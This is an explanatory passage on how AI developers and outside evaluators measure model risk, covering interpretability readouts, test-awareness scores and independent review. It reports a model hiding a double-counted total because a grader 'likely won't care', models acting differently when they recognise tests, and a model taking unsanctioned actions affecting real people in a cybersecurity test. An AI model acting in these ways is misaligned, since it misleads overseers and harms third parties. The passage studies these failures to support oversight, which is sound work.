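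Developers can also choose which errors to accept. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and a less capable model answered instead. A false alarm therefore gave the user a somewhat worse answer, which is a much smaller loss than withholding a whole model.

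For Opus 5, Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. A Claude-based investigator searched these descriptions for signs that the model's internal state didn't match its visible reasoning. In one case, the model was auditing expenses under two rules that would count the same receipt twice. Its visible reasoning included a plan to note the overlap. The decoded activations referred to a grader who "likely won't care", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without a note.

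A behavioural test would have caught the wrong total but not the apparent reason for it. However, the activations came from a snapshot of Opus 5 earlier than the released version. The investigator also worked mainly on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so the findings don't show how often such mismatches occur in ordinary use.

In a more direct intervention for the Mythos Preview risk assessment, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations associated with being tested and reran the behavioural tests. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic counted this as one of two reasons to think that awareness of testing had not undermined its assessment. The more important reason was monitored use inside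 the company, where the model does real work. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the suppression method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real.

Even the modest increase is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* relays two readings of a similar result for an earlier model. One is that the model may be more willing to assist misuse when deployed than in tests. The other is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. In that case, suppressing the thought makes the model worse at recognizing misuse, an effect that deployment would not have.

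Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of model behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Behavioural evidence doesn't always come with clear thresholds either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on its models but judges by feel whether they have crossed a risk threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but asks what result would have triggered the stricter threshold for biological weapons. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further, arguing that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An internal measurement would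 therefore be an alternative to expert judgement rather than to a well-calibrated test.

### Models that recognize tests

The best argument for an internal measurement is that behavioural tests become less informative when models can recognize them. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. This makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

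A small experiment suggests how much this could matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

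Checking whether a model says it suspects a test isn't enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that in one evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs. When asked directly, it could tell real deployment data from a synthetic copy 95% of the time. The institute warned, in findings that Anthropic reproduces, that models may act on such knowledge without mentioning it.

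Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Outputs alone can't easily settle this, since both explanations predict good behaviour in tests.

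*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's internal score for test awareness. An investigator with tools for reading activations examines each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

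This is close to what a release decision needs, because it is a number for a whole model with a defined cutoff for each transcript. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that, nobody can work out whether 43% is too high. A model that recognizes a test but behaves as it would otherwise is not a problem, and Anthropic asks for that consistency in its published principles for Claude. The score also depends on how a judge model interprets the readouts, so part of the rise could come from clearer readouts or a more generous judge.

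Lowering the score would be a poor goal for training, because a model could learn to represent its suspicion in a form that the readout doesn't detect. The score would then fall while the model's behaviour in tests stayed just as unrepresentative. A low score would therefore be more convincing if developers had kept the readout out of training and shown that it works on models known to behave differently in tests.

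Outsiders would also need to be able to check the measurement. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.2 before release using some information from Anthropic and API access, which lets a tester send prompts and read answers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) based its assessment of the company's case on misalignment solely on the company's report. Neither arrangement would let a reviewer recompute a measurement from the model's activations. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, following Anthropic's announcement about access for independent evaluators.
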